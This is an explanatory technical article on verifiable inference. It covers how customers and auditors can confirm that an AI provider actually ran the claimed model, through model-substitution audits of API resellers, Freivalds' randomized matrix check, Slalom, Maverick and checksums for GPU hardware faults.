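# Verifiable inference: confirming that a claimed neural network computation was actually performed

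## The claim to be checked, and who might break it

Verifiable inference is a group of techniques for giving evidence that a particular neural network produced a particular output. Inference means running a trained network. The prover, usually the company that hosts the model, runs the network and supplies the evidence. The verifier checks the evidence, and may be a customer, an outside evaluator or a regulator. The verifier usually has far less computing power than the prover and often has no copy of the model.

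Most people who use large language models do not run the models themselves. They send a prompt to an API, a service that other programs can call over the internet, and get back only text, as Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable*. Users cannot tell from the text which model wrote it, whether the server ran a compressed copy, or whether it cut the reply short. Resellers and routing services add to the doubt because they pass requests for a named model to a backend that the customer never sees.

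### What the claim fixes

Solberg writes the claim as

y = F(W, x, r)

Here y is the output, a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of the other letters specifies something that could otherwise be varied to change y.

The function F includes the architecture, the number of layers, the rules for picking tokens and stopping, and the way every step rounds its result. Computers round because they store numbers in a limited number of bits. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 changes W, while rounding the intermediate values more coarsely changes F. On ordinary GPUs, rounding also depends on details such as how many requests the server handles together, so F has to be specified carefully.

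W stands for the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. A company with a closed model will not share them, so it gives the verifier a commitment instead, which is a short published value that ties the company to those weights without containing them.

The input x must include everything the model reads. This is often more than the customer's message, because providers add system prompts (standing instructions), templates and the results of tool calls. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) puts the hidden prompts under the same published commitment as the weights, so that the provider cannot secretly swap them and the customer still cannot read them.

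Finally, r is the sampling seed. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the server uses a random number to pick one. If the server could choose r freely, it could generate a hundred replies and send the one it preferred, and the claim would still be true of that reply. In Solberg's system, the seed therefore depends on a random value from the client.

Execution integrity means that y is the result of running F with W on x and r. Output correctness means that y is a right answer to the question. A reply can have either property without the other.

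### What the model computes

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (64 in Qwen2.5-32B, one of the models Solberg uses). Most of the work in each layer is matrix multiplication. If the vectors of n tokens form the rows of a matrix X with d columns, multiplying X by a weight matrix with d rows and m columns takes n × d × m multiplications. Attention, the step that adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, also consists mainly of matrix products, but both matrices in those products depend on the input.

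Nonlinear steps come between the matrix products. Normalisation rescales each vector, softmax turns a row of scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and an activation function transforms each number separately. These steps account for little of the arithmetic, but the network needs them because two successive weight matrices with no nonlinear step between them could do no more than a single matrix. They are also awkward to prove, because proof systems work most naturally with addition and multiplication.

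A run has two phases. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt at once, so X has as many rows as the prompt has tokens. In decoding, it produces one token at a time, with a single new row per step, and reuses stored values from the earlier tokens. Decoding has to be sequential because each token depends on the one before, but a checker who already has the finished reply can process all of it at once, as in prefill.

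### What a provider can change

Song gives the fullest list of changes that would save a provider money. The list uses three technical terms. A distilled model is a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one. A mixture-of-experts model has many sub-networks but uses only a few for each token. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts tokens and the large model checks them, which legitimately saves time as long as the check happens.

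| Change | Where the claim fails |
|---|---|
| A smaller, distilled or older model, perhaps only at busy times | W, and usually F |
| Coarser number formats for weights, stored values or attention | W or F |
| Skipped layers, or fewer experts per token | F |
| A truncated context, with earlier turns or stored values dropped | x or F |
| A different system prompt, or less hidden reasoning | x or F |
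| Draft tokens that the large model never checked | F |
| A cached reply to the same or a similar request | x or r |

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gave the name "model substitution" to a provider's covert use of a model other than the one the customer pays for, and analysed how the provider might hide it. In randomized substitution, the provider sends only some of the requests to the cheaper substitute. In benchmark evasion, the provider reserves the real model for test questions, which are often recognisable.

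Providers can deviate from the claimed computation without intending fraud. *API-TAIL* (2026) lists settings that honest providers change without documenting them, including the sampling temperature (how random the choice of tokens is), repetition penalties and default system prompts. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) adds misconfiguration as a possible reason why the wrong model answers.

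### What audits of commercial endpoints have found

Several groups have tried to detect model substitution using only the text that an API returns. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) collected completions of the same prompts from an API and from a reference copy of the model, and tested whether both sets could come from one distribution. Its best test counts the positions at which two completions have the same token. If completions agree noticeably more within each set than across the two, the test rejects the hypothesis that the models are the same.

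In simulations with about 25 prompts and ten samples per prompt, this test detected distortions such as quantization (coarser number formats) and watermarking with a median power of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints serving four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, some by more than an entirely different model would have. The test doesn't identify the cause of a difference, though, and a badly implemented decoding setting can lead to a rejection as easily as a cheaper model can.

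These auditors could run their own reference copy of Llama because its weights are public. Closed models are harder to audit, and the market for reselling them is less transparent. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs, which are services that resell access to proprietary models, often in regions the developer does not serve, without documenting where the requests go. They found 17 such services in use across 187 academic papers. They then audited three of the services, testing eight models on each, for 24 endpoints in all. They used LLMmap, a tool that sends crafted queries and compares the replies with a database of known models.

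Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the right model but at an unusually large distance. Two resellers' "GPT-5" looked most like GLM-4-9B, a small open model, and at two resellers DeepSeek's reasoning model behaved like DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

That headline figure is probably too high as an estimate of cheating. Two of the eleven mismatches point to a larger model than the customer ordered (GPT-4o in place of GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini), which a reseller trying to save money would be unlikely to supply. LLMmap's error rate is also disputed. Zhang and colleagues measured 3% false alarms and 5% misses on six endpoints they built themselves, three honest and three not. But *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that LLMmap wrongly flagged 5 of 16 genuine endpoints, and 19 of 30 in a further test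 that varied system prompts, temperatures and added documents.

Some of the evidence from Zhang and colleagues does not depend on the fingerprints. Gemini-2.5-flash scored 83.82% on a set of medical exam questions through Google's own API, but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. LLMmap still identified all three resellers' endpoints as Gemini-2.5-flash, so something other than a swapped model may have caused the drop. Zhang and colleagues do not claim to know the cause.

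Fang and colleagues designed their own audit to avoid accusing honest providers. It uses questions about facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, obscure enough that other models often answer differently. The genuine model keeps giving the same answer, which need not be correct. The auditor gathers between about a hundred and seven hundred such questions, asks the genuine model again to measure how often its answers change, and sets an upper bound p₀ on that rate. If the suspect endpoint then gives k mismatches in n valid answers, the auditor computes the probability of k or more mismatches at rate p₀ and flags the endpoint if it is under 5%.

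In controlled tests on 16 endpoints, this method caught all 155 substitutions by a cheaper or similarly priced model and raised no false alarms in 16 trials without a substitution. In the field, it flagged 7 of 28 endpoints across six reselling platforms, and six of the flagged endpoints were sold as Claude models. On one platform, the model sold as Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed with the reference on 47.9% of questions, while the real model disagreed with itself on 4.3%. Seven platforms sold Opus 4.6 in a cheaper and a more expensive tier, and the audit flagged the cheaper tier on five of them and the more expensive tier on one. Fang and colleagues say that a flag alone does not establish a cause, but this pattern fits cost cutting and is hard to explain as an accident.

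Partial substitution is harder to detect. In simulations, an audit with two rounds of questions reached a 95% detection rate only once the reseller diverted 15–34% of requests to a budget model, or 22–55% to a model of similar class. A reseller who diverted 5% of requests would probably go undetected.

Other work looks for signals that are less affected by honest variation. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that providers' own system prompts cause text-based tests to flag honest endpoints, and it instead tests which tools a model calls. The method rejected all 630 mismatched model pairs in its evaluation. However, all of these methods judge a model by its behaviour, which another model can imitate. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* cites an attack in which researchers fine-tuned a weaker model to fool fingerprinting audits. Even a perfect audit only assesses an endpoint over some period, while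 a customer about to act on a particular reply needs evidence about that reply.

### Four ways to get a wrong result

The claim y = F(W, x, r) might fail because a provider cuts costs or for other reasons, and the right defence depends on the reason.

The most innocent cause of a false claim is a hardware fault. A chip occasionally returns a wrong number without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. This is rare on any one chip but a concern across a large fleet. Hardware faults don't adapt to the check, so a fixed test that catches most random errors is enough.

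A provider cutting costs does adapt, since it knows how the check works and can choose which requests to cheat on. But cheating only makes sense if it costs less than honest work, including the cost of passing the check. Song relies on this. At its default settings, his system still accepts a reply if the provider skipped up to just under half of the computation, measured by cost. He chose those settings because the realistic ways of saving money affect more of the computation than that. For instance, sending a request to a cheaper model makes practically all of the computation behind that reply wrong.

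Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, describes an intruder with access to the inference server who tampers with the stream of tokens but leaves a reply that still seems competent. Changing a single token in a shell command or a payment instruction might be enough to cause harm. A check that is good enough against a provider trying to save money can therefore be useless against an intruder, who doesn't have that aim. Song explicitly excludes small tampering with output tokens from his system's guarantees.

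The provider is the victim in this case and has its own reasons to want proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026*, from the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, makes this point about insider threats and tampering during deployment. Some evidence suggests that access to inference servers is a practical problem. Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, recounts a campaign in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts and watched for anyone who used them, after which the routing service OpenRouter disconnected three providers. A proof of execution would not have caught these prompt leaks, since the replies could still have been genuine.

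The last case is a developer who misdescribes its own model. Its claim about the computation can be true, because it runs exactly the weights it committed to, but the published safety results came from different weights. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) observes that outsiders have to take the evaluation results of closed models at face value. It proposes proving the model's outputs on the test set and bundling the proofs into a certificate. If the certificate and the everyday replies refer to the same commitment, a customer can tell that the tested model is the one in service. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) mentions a similar use for regulators, who could check that a provider's chips are serving approved models. A proof cannot show that a developer's description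 of the weights, or of how they were produced, is accurate.

Cost cutting, intrusion and misdescription all call for a defence against deliberate cheating. Hardware faults do not.

### The vocabulary of proofs

An audit's detection rate applies only to the substitutions the auditors tested. Cryptographers want a guarantee against every strategy a cheater might use, including ones nobody has thought of yet, and they have standard terms for such a guarantee.

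Most of these proofs use arithmetic in a finite field, which here means the integers modulo a prime p. With p = 7, 3 × 5 = 15 leaves remainder 1, so dividing by 3 is the same as multiplying by 5. Nothing needs rounding, so a sum comes out the same in any order. But numbers wrap around, so 15 and 1 are the same element of this field. A prover could exploit this to get a wrong calculation accepted, so the proof system has to guarantee that values stay small enough. Solberg's field has a prime just under 2³¹, and a sum of 2¹⁵ products of 8-bit integers can already reach 2²⁹.

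A commitment is a value that the prover publishes to fix its data in advance. It is binding if the prover cannot find a second set of data that fits the same value, and hiding if the value reveals nothing about the data. A cryptographic hash of a file is the simplest example of a binding commitment. In Anthropic's prototype FlashProve, the commitment to Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion parameters, takes up 6.5 MB, according to Pogorelec. A commitment alone proves nothing about a reply, so the proof has to show that the reply was computed from the committed data.

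Completeness means the verifier accepts an honest prover's evidence. A completeness failure corresponds to a false alarm in an audit. Song's target is for an honest service to fail to produce a proof for at most one in 2²⁰ replies, or about one in a million.

Soundness protects against cheating. The soundness error ε is the highest probability with which any prover can get a false statement accepted. The protection usually comes from a challenge, a random value that the prover learns only after it has fixed its answer. If one round of a check accepts a false statement with probability at most 1/2, twenty independent rounds reduce that to at most 2⁻²⁰. A prover that can retry in private can keep trying until it draws a challenge it can pass, so ε must be small enough to make success unlikely even over many attempts. Song allows for 2⁶⁴ attempts over the life of a service and still aims for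 an error of at most 2⁻⁴⁰.

A succinct proof is much shorter than the computation, and checking it is much faster than redoing the computation. When Qwen2.5-32B processes a sequence of 16,384 tokens, the trace (all the intermediate values of the run) contains about 600 billion numbers. Solberg's proofs are at most 477 MiB, which is large for a proof but far smaller than the trace.

A proof is zero-knowledge if it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. A company with a closed model needs this as well as a good commitment, because the proof itself can leak information. Solberg's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and he estimates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights.

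## Freivalds' check on a matrix product

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the work in a transformer, so a cheap way to check matrix products covers most of a model run. Rūsiņš Freivalds, a Latvian computer scientist, published such a check in 1977. Suppose a prover sends a matrix C and claims that it is the product of two matrices A and B, which the verifier also has. The verifier then takes four steps:

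1. It draws a random vector r. (In this section r means this vector, not the sampling seed.)
2. It multiplies B by r and then A by the result, which gives A(Br).
3. It multiplies C by r, which gives Cr.
4. It accepts C if A(Br) = Cr and rejects it otherwise.

If C = AB, then Cr = A(Br) for every vector r, because (AB)r = A(Br). An honest prover therefore always passes if the arithmetic is exact, though floating-point rounding can make the two sides differ slightly. The verifier saves work by computing Br first and then multiplying the result by A, which avoids multiplying two matrices.

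### A small example

Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The product AB has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the prover claims 51 instead of 50.

With r = (1, 1), the verifier gets Br = (11, 15) and A(Br) = (41, 93). The false C gives Cr = (41, 94), so the verifier rejects it. If the verifier picks each entry of r by tossing a coin, there are four possible vectors:

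| r | A(Br) | Cr with the false C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Missed |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Missed |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Caught |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Caught |

The wrong number is in the second column of C, so the second entry of r multiplies it. When that entry is 0, which happens half the time, the check misses the error. Choosing entries from a wider range makes a miss less likely. If the verifier works modulo 7 and draws each entry from 0 to 6, it misses the error one time in seven.

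However, 50 and 57 are equal modulo 7, so the check would never catch a claim of 57 in place of 50. The verifier therefore needs a prime larger than the range of possible entries, and it must reject claimed entries outside that range.

### Why the error is at most 1/p

Let D = AB − C. The verifier accepts exactly when Dr is zero in every position. If C is wrong, D has at least one nonzero entry, say D_jk in row j and column k. Position j of Dr is the sum

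D_j1 r_1 + D_j2 r_2 + … + D_jn r_n

Suppose the verifier draws r_k last. The other terms then add up to a fixed number u, and the check can pass only if D_jk r_k = −u. Because D_jk is nonzero, it has an inverse in the field, so exactly one value of r_k satisfies this equation. If the verifier draws r_k uniformly from the p elements of the field, it draws that value with probability 1/p. If r_k is a random bit, at most one of 0 and 1 is the solution, so the probability is at most 1/2. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives this short argument for random bits. Tramèr and Boneh (2018), in *Slalom*, state it for entries drawn from any set S of field elements, where the error is at most 1/|S|.

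This bound holds for matrices of any size and any pattern of errors, including one chosen by an adversary. The worst case is a single wrong entry among 16.8 million, as an intruder might introduce, and the verifier misses it with probability 1/p. Bigger discrepancies are usually easier to catch. When r is uniform over the field, the exact probability of a miss is 1/p raised to the rank of D (its number of linearly independent rows), and a provider that swapped in a different model's weights would typically give D a high rank.

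A mismatch in any round proves that C is wrong, but agreement in every round only makes a wrong C very unlikely. After k rounds, each with an independent random vector, the chance of accepting a wrong C is at most 1/2ᵏ if the vector's entries are random bits and 1/pᵏ if they are drawn from the field of p elements. Forty rounds with random bits reduce this chance to about one in a trillion, and two rounds with a prime near 2³¹ reduce it to about 2⁻⁶².

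### What the check costs

Multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices by the usual method takes 4096³, or about 6.9 × 10¹⁰, multiplications and almost as many additions, for a total of about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. The check multiplies a matrix by a vector three times. Each of these products takes about 1.7 × 10⁷ multiplications and about as many additions, so the check takes about 10⁸ operations, roughly 1,400 times fewer than the full multiplication. Even forty rounds with random bits would take about 34 times fewer operations.

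Measured savings are smaller than the operation counts suggest, partly because a matrix-vector product uses each matrix entry only once, so the processor spends much of its time waiting for memory. Tramèr and Boneh repeated the check until its error probability was at most 2⁻⁴⁰ and timed it on an ordinary processor. For the larger operations, the check was 10 to 100 times faster than the computation itself.

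### Why the challenge has to come last

The proof assumes that r is independent of D, but a prover who knows r before sending C can break that assumption. If r is (1, 1), for example, the check compares only row sums. A prover who knows this in advance can send a C with rows (19, 22) and (44, 49), which has two wrong entries, and both sides of the check will still equal (41, 93).

The same trick works for any r. The prover adds an error matrix E with Er = 0 to the true product. This condition puts one linear equation on each row of E, so in a row of 4,096 entries the prover can choose 4,095 freely and use the last one to cancel their effect. Repeating the check with vectors the prover already knows hardly helps, since each extra vector removes only one more free entry per row.

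The verifier can avoid this by drawing r only after receiving C, or by drawing r in advance and keeping it secret. A fixed public vector is still useful against hardware faults.

### The problem of a single token

So far both factors have been large matrices, as they are in prefill. In decoding, the model multiplies a weight matrix W by the vector x of one new token. To check a claimed result y = Wx, the verifier would multiply both sides by a random row vector r and compare (rW)x with ry. But computing rW takes as many multiplications as computing Wx, so the verifier would save no work over computing Wx directly.

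The reason is that the check always needs one pass over the weights, however many tokens share it. For a 4096 × 4096 weight matrix, the multiplications come out as follows:

| Tokens processed together | Product | Check | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 1.7 × 10⁷ | None |
| 10 | 1.7 × 10⁸ | 1.7 × 10⁷ | 10-fold |
| 100 | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 1.8 × 10⁷ | 95-fold |
| 1,000 | 1.7 × 10¹⁰ | 2.5 × 10⁷ | 670-fold |

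The verifier can wait until the reply is complete, when it has many inputs x₁, x₂, … for the same matrix W and a claimed output for each. It multiplies each pair by its own random number, then adds up the inputs and outputs separately. It then tests whether W times the combined input equals the combined output. If any claimed output is wrong, the combined output is wrong too, except with probability 1/p. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026), in *Maverick*, call this optimistic verification because the user reads the tokens before the verifier checks them.

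Even if the verifier waits, it still has to make that one pass over the weights. A data centre can do this, but a laptop with 30 GB of memory cannot hold the 400 GB of weights in a model like Llama 4. Tramèr and Boneh found a way to do the pass in advance.

### Slalom: a secret projection of the weights

In Slalom, the verifier is a secure enclave inside the provider's own machine. An enclave is a protected part of a processor whose code and data the rest of the machine is not supposed to read or alter. A GPU in the same machine ran the networks more than fifty times faster than the enclaves Tramèr and Boneh used, but nothing protected the GPU from tampering. Slalom therefore uses the GPU to compute the matrix products and the enclave to check the results.

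The method relies on the fact that weights do not change between requests. Before any request arrives, the enclave draws a secret row vector s and computes v = sW for each weight matrix W. It stores s and v, and no longer needs W. When a request comes in, each layer goes like this:

1. The enclave rounds the layer's input x to integers and sends it to the GPU.
2. The GPU returns y, which should equal Wx.
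3. The enclave checks that sy = vx. Each side is a product of two vectors, so this takes one multiplication per entry of x and y.
4. The enclave applies the nonlinear step to y itself, which gives the input to the next layer.

For a 4096 × 4096 matrix, the check now takes 8,192 multiplications per round, about 2,000 times fewer than computing the product. The data the enclave had to store also fell, from 550 MB to 36 MB for VGG16, an image classifier.

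Tramèr and Boneh show that using the same secret s for n checks increases the probability of accepting a false answer by at most a factor of n, even though the prover might learn something about s from each attempt. A false answer with error vector Δ = Wx − y passes only if sΔ = 0, which is true for at most a fraction 1/|S| of the possible secrets. If the answer is rejected, the prover learns only that s is not among those secrets. After n different attempts, the prover has therefore covered at most a fraction n/|S| of the possible secrets.

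Once a false answer has passed, the prover can safely repeat the same error, because sΔ will be zero every time. The prover may not know that the answer passed unless it can see whether the verifier accepted. A verifier that draws a new secret after the first rejection is safer than the factor of n suggests, because honest answers always pass and so reveal nothing about s. The prover's first false answer must therefore pass by a blind guess.

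Slalom runs two rounds per layer with entries of s between −2¹⁹ and 2¹⁹, so the error probability per layer is about 2⁻⁴⁰. For a network with 50 layers, Tramèr and Boneh calculate that the chance that the enclave accepts a wrong result is less than 1 in 22 billion. Rounding the weights and inputs to integers reduced accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, by at most half a percentage point.

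Compared with running everything inside the enclave, Slalom raised throughput by up to 20.3 times for VGG16 and by 3.6 times for MobileNet, a network designed to do little computation per layer. Part of the gain for VGG16 came from the enclave's 128 MB memory limit, which was too small for the whole model. But when Tramèr and Boneh repeated the test on the same processor outside the enclave, where memory was not a constraint, they found savings of 19.5 times for VGG16 and 8.9 times for MobileNet.

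These were small image classifiers, and the verifier was only centimetres from the prover. Slalom's method requires additional work when remote customers use a language model, because each customer needs its own secret, and computing v for each new secret means reading all the model's weights again.

### Maverick: spreading errors with a code

Merbaum and colleagues wanted a check whose preparation could be public and whose challenges would take little computation to replace. They start with a sparse challenge, a vector e with only t nonzero entries, so the verifier needs to read only t rows of the weight matrix W to compute eW.

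On its own, a sparse challenge will usually miss a single wrong entry. If y has m entries and only one is wrong, the verifier can detect the error only if that entry is among its t positions, so it misses the error with probability at least 1 − t/m. With 31 positions out of 4,096, that probability is more than 99%.

Maverick solves this with an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to data so that even a small difference between two messages becomes a large difference between their encoded versions. Using the earlier matrices, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let x = (6, 8), so that the true result is Wx = (22, 50). If the prover claims (22, 51), checking one of the two entries at random would catch the error only half the time.

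We now encode every pair (a, b) as the four numbers a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b and a + 4b. The claimed result becomes 73, 124, 175 and 226. Encoding the rows of W the same way gives four new rows, (4, 6), (7, 10), (10, 14) and (13, 18). Multiplying each by x gives 72, 122, 172 and 222. The two lists differ in all four positions, so checking any one position reveals the error.

A prover who knows the code can do slightly better. The false result (21, 51) is encoded as 72, 123, 174 and 225, which matches the true list in the first position. No false result can match in more than one position, because the errors a and b in its two entries are not both zero, so a + zb is zero for at most one value of z.

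The Reed–Solomon code extends this method to long vectors. It treats the m entries of a vector as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates the polynomial at N points. A nonzero polynomial with m coefficients has at most m − 1 zeros, so with N = 2m, any error in the vector changes more than half of the encoded entries.

The full protocol has a preparation step and an online check:

1. Someone encodes each weight matrix W in advance to get a taller matrix Q. This takes a pass over all the weights, but only once for all customers.
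2. The server computes y and sends it to the client.
3. The client picks t positions at random and a random nonzero multiplier for each. It adds up the chosen rows of Q with these multipliers and multiplies the sum by x.
4. It encodes y, adds up the same positions with the same multipliers, and accepts if the two numbers match.

If every error shows up in at least a fraction δ of the encoded positions, the probability of accepting a false y is at most

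(1 − δ)ᵗ + 1/(p − 1)

The first term is the chance that all t positions miss the error. The second is the chance that the client samples at least one position with an error but its multipliers make the errors cancel. In the single-matrix benchmarks, δ is 1/2, t is 31 and p is just under 2³¹, so one round misses an error with a probability of about 2⁻³⁰. Two rounds bring this probability well below the target of 2⁻⁴⁰. The bound holds against a prover with unlimited computing power.

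Because the code and the weights are public, anyone can recompute Q or check a published copy. But the server must not know the positions and multipliers in the client's challenge before it has fixed y, or it could arrange for its errors to cancel, as before. The client therefore draws the challenge after receiving y or keeps it secret.

The check also has overhead, so it saves no time on small matrices. In single-threaded tests, verifying a product with a 1,024 × 1,024 matrix took 0.25 ms, the same as computing it. Verification was 9 times faster than computation for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and 34 times faster for a 16,384 × 16,384 matrix.

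A model has hundreds of weight matrices, and combining the rows of Q for each one takes up most of the client's time. Merbaum and colleagues show how to pass this work to the server too. Once the server has fixed all its outputs, the client reveals e, and the server returns the combined rows for every matrix. The client then checks this answer with a second code and a second sparse challenge. This second check takes little computation because e is sparse, so the client looks up only a small block of precomputed numbers. The method requires one more exchange of messages and more storage for precomputed data.

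### Running Maverick on large models

In Maverick's verification-only mode, the customer sends a prompt and the server runs the whole model. Along with each token, the server sends the output of every matrix-vector product. For Qwen3-32B, it sends 257 vectors per token, four for each of the 64 layers and one at the end.

The client works through the model in order, starting from the prompt. It computes the nonlinear steps itself to get the input to each matrix product, then checks the server's output for that product. At the end, it confirms that the server picked the token with the highest score. If the model samples tokens at random, the client and server can agree on a seed in advance.

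This covers each part of the claim y = F(W, x, r) from the previous section. The weights come from the public release, and the client wrote the prompt, replays the nonlinear steps, and knows the seed. But F is Maverick's own version of the model, because the check needs exact integers. Maverick rounds the weights to 8 bits and scales each input so that no sum can wrap around the prime. After every product, the client converts the result back to floating point so the numbers do not grow from layer to layer.

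The rounding has little effect on quality. On a standard text, it changed perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, by 0.04% for Qwen3-32B and 0.2% for Llama 4. The reference versions of both models already used 8-bit weights, so these figures exclude any effect of that earlier rounding.

Merbaum and colleagues tested two weak clients, a laptop without a separate GPU and a desktop with a 16 GB GPU. Each had a 1 Gb/s connection to a data-centre server. The Llama 4 model in the test also happens to be called Maverick.

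| | Laptop | Desktop |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, verified tokens per second | About 8 | About 18 |
| Speed-up over running Qwen3-32B locally | More than 200-fold | 81- to 110-fold |
| Llama 4, verified tokens per second | 7–15 | 24–33 |

The speed-ups are less impressive than they look, because neither machine could fit Qwen3-32B in memory. Running it locally meant reading parts of the model from disk for every token, and the laptop took almost an hour to generate a 128-token reply. The absolute speeds are better evidence, since they include verification and are fast enough for a conversation. Llama 4 is 12 times larger than Qwen3-32B but ran faster on the desktop, because it is a mixture-of-experts model and the server has less to send for each token.

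In these runs the clients combined the rows of Q ahead of time, kept the result secret and reused it for every request instead of drawing a new challenge each time. Used this way, Maverick's check is essentially the same as Slalom's, which uses a stored secret projection of each weight matrix. The code therefore contributes little to the headline speeds, which come mainly from reusing the secret and having the server stream everything in one go.

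The code matters when the client wants new challenges. In a separate test on the desktop, Merbaum and colleagues replaced the challenges after every request. Maverick read 747 MB to do this and took about 1.5 seconds, while Slalom's method took more than 7 seconds because it had to read all 32 GB of weights. Maverick's throughput was 1.5 to 3 times higher on short requests, but the two methods did equally well on longer ones because both could prepare the next challenge in the background. This advantage requires the client to keep Q on disk, which takes 256 GB for Qwen3-32B. A client that reuses its challenges needs only 1.65 GB for Qwen3-32B and 3.3 GB for Llama 4.

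### What the verifier still needs

Freivalds' check requires the prover to do only the ordinary computation. Much of the overhead comes from the verifier's work and from sending data between the two.

The heaviest part is transferring intermediate results. For Qwen3-32B, the server sends 13.8 MB for each token, while the token itself is a few bytes of text. At 8 tokens per second, this almost fills a 1 Gb/s connection, and a provider serving a thousand such customers at once would have to send nearly a terabit per second. The laptop also needs the outputs for every token in the prompt. For a 1,000-token prompt, that is about 14 GB, or close to two minutes of transfer before the first word of the reply. The desktop avoids this transfer by processing the prompt on its own GPU. It also keeps 71 of the 256 layer matrices in GPU memory and computes those products itself, which halves the traffic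 during decoding.

The verifier also has to do the nonlinear steps. In VGG16 they took only about 1.5% of the computation. In a language model, Maverick's client has to handle attention as well, which takes more computation as the text gets longer. With Qwen3-32B, the laptop's computation became the bottleneck for prompts of 2,048 tokens or more. The client's results must also match the server's to the last bit, or the next check will fail. Merbaum and colleagues therefore wrote versions of these steps that use only basic operations that every standard processor rounds in the same way. A provider would have to run those versions too.

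*CommitLLM*, a 2026 protocol from the Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass, combines commitments with audits to reduce routine overhead. It uses Freivalds-style checks for the large matrix products and lets the provider keep its normal GPU software. Recording the data needed for an audit slowed serving by 12–14%, and a routine audit of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took 1.3 ms per token on an ordinary processor.

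Finally, the verifier needs the weights or something computed from them. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) points out that a commitment to the weights is not enough, because nobody can compute a random projection of the weights from it. The verifier also cannot rely on a provider with a closed model to compute the projection sW, because the provider would have to know s and could then construct errors that pass the check. The provider could also lie about the projection.

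Even if a provider solved that problem, the intermediate results would reveal the model's weights. With each token, the customer receives an exact input and output for every weight matrix the token passes through. A matrix with 5,000 columns is fully determined by its outputs on 5,000 linearly independent inputs, so a customer could reconstruct it after a few thousand tokens. This is not a concern for open-weight models, because their weights are already public. The customer can download the weights from the developer, compute the projections once, delete the weights, and then use any provider willing to send the intermediate results.

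## Checksums that catch hardware faults in GPU computation

A company that runs its own GPUs also has reason to check matrix products, because a defective chip can return a wrong number without warning. This is easier than checking an untrusted provider, since the company already has the weights, inputs and intermediate results, and nobody is choosing the errors to evade the check. The usual method is algorithm-based fault tolerance (ABFT), which adds a few redundant numbers to the inputs of a calculation and uses them to test the result.

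Huang and Abraham introduced the method in *Algorithm-Based Fault Tolerance for Matrix Operations* (1984). At the time, systems that could survive a processor failure usually ran every calculation on several processors and took a vote, which multiplied the cost of the hardware. Their method needs only one extra row and one extra column.

### Row sums and column sums

To multiply A by B, the scheme takes four steps:

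1. Add a row to the bottom of A that contains the sum of each column.
2. Add a column to the right of B that contains the sum of each row.
3. Multiply the two enlarged matrices. The result contains AB, plus an extra column with the expected row sums of AB and an extra row with its expected column sums.
4. Add up the rows and columns of AB and compare them with the expected sums.

With the matrices from the previous section, A has rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), so its extra row is (4, 6). B has rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), so its extra column contains 11 and 15. The enlarged product is:

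| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Expected row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 50 | 93 |
| Expected column sum | 62 | 72 | 134 |

Suppose a fault turns 50 into 51. The second row now adds up to 94 instead of 93, and the second column to 73 instead of 72. The first row and first column still match their checksums, so the wrong entry must be in row 2, column 2. It is 1 too large, so subtracting 1 corrects it without repeating the multiplication.

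Many GPU versions find the error from the rows alone by adding a second, weighted sum, which multiplies each entry by its column number. Row 2 should give 1 × 43 + 2 × 50 = 143, but with the fault it gives 145. The weighted sum is off by 2 and the plain sum by 1, so the error is in column 2 / 1 = 2. This works as long as each row contains at most one error.

For two 4096 × 4096 matrices, the extra row and column add about 0.05% to the number of multiplications. The measured overhead is much higher, as it is with Freivalds' check.

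### How often GPUs fail silently

Concern about silent data corruption grew after 2021, when Google engineers described "mercurial cores", processor cores that occasionally gave wrong results because of defects that factory tests had missed. According to tianpan.co's *When the Hardware Lies* (2026), Google traced corrupted encryption keys and broken database indexes to such cores. Meta (2025) puts the rate of silent corruption at about one fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for random bit flips. Meta gives no time period for either figure, so they are hard to convert into failures per day.

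The most detailed data on silent corruption come from training, which uses the same chips as inference and mostly the same operations. In training, thousands of GPUs work on one model for weeks, and a single wrong number can spread to all of them. When Meta trained Llama 3 on up to 16,000 GPUs, silent corruption caused 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026). *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a hardware failure every 2.78 hours for the same run. At that rate, 1.4% would mean an interruption from silent corruption about every eight days. The paper also cites a report from Google of one event every one to two weeks in Google's AI clusters.

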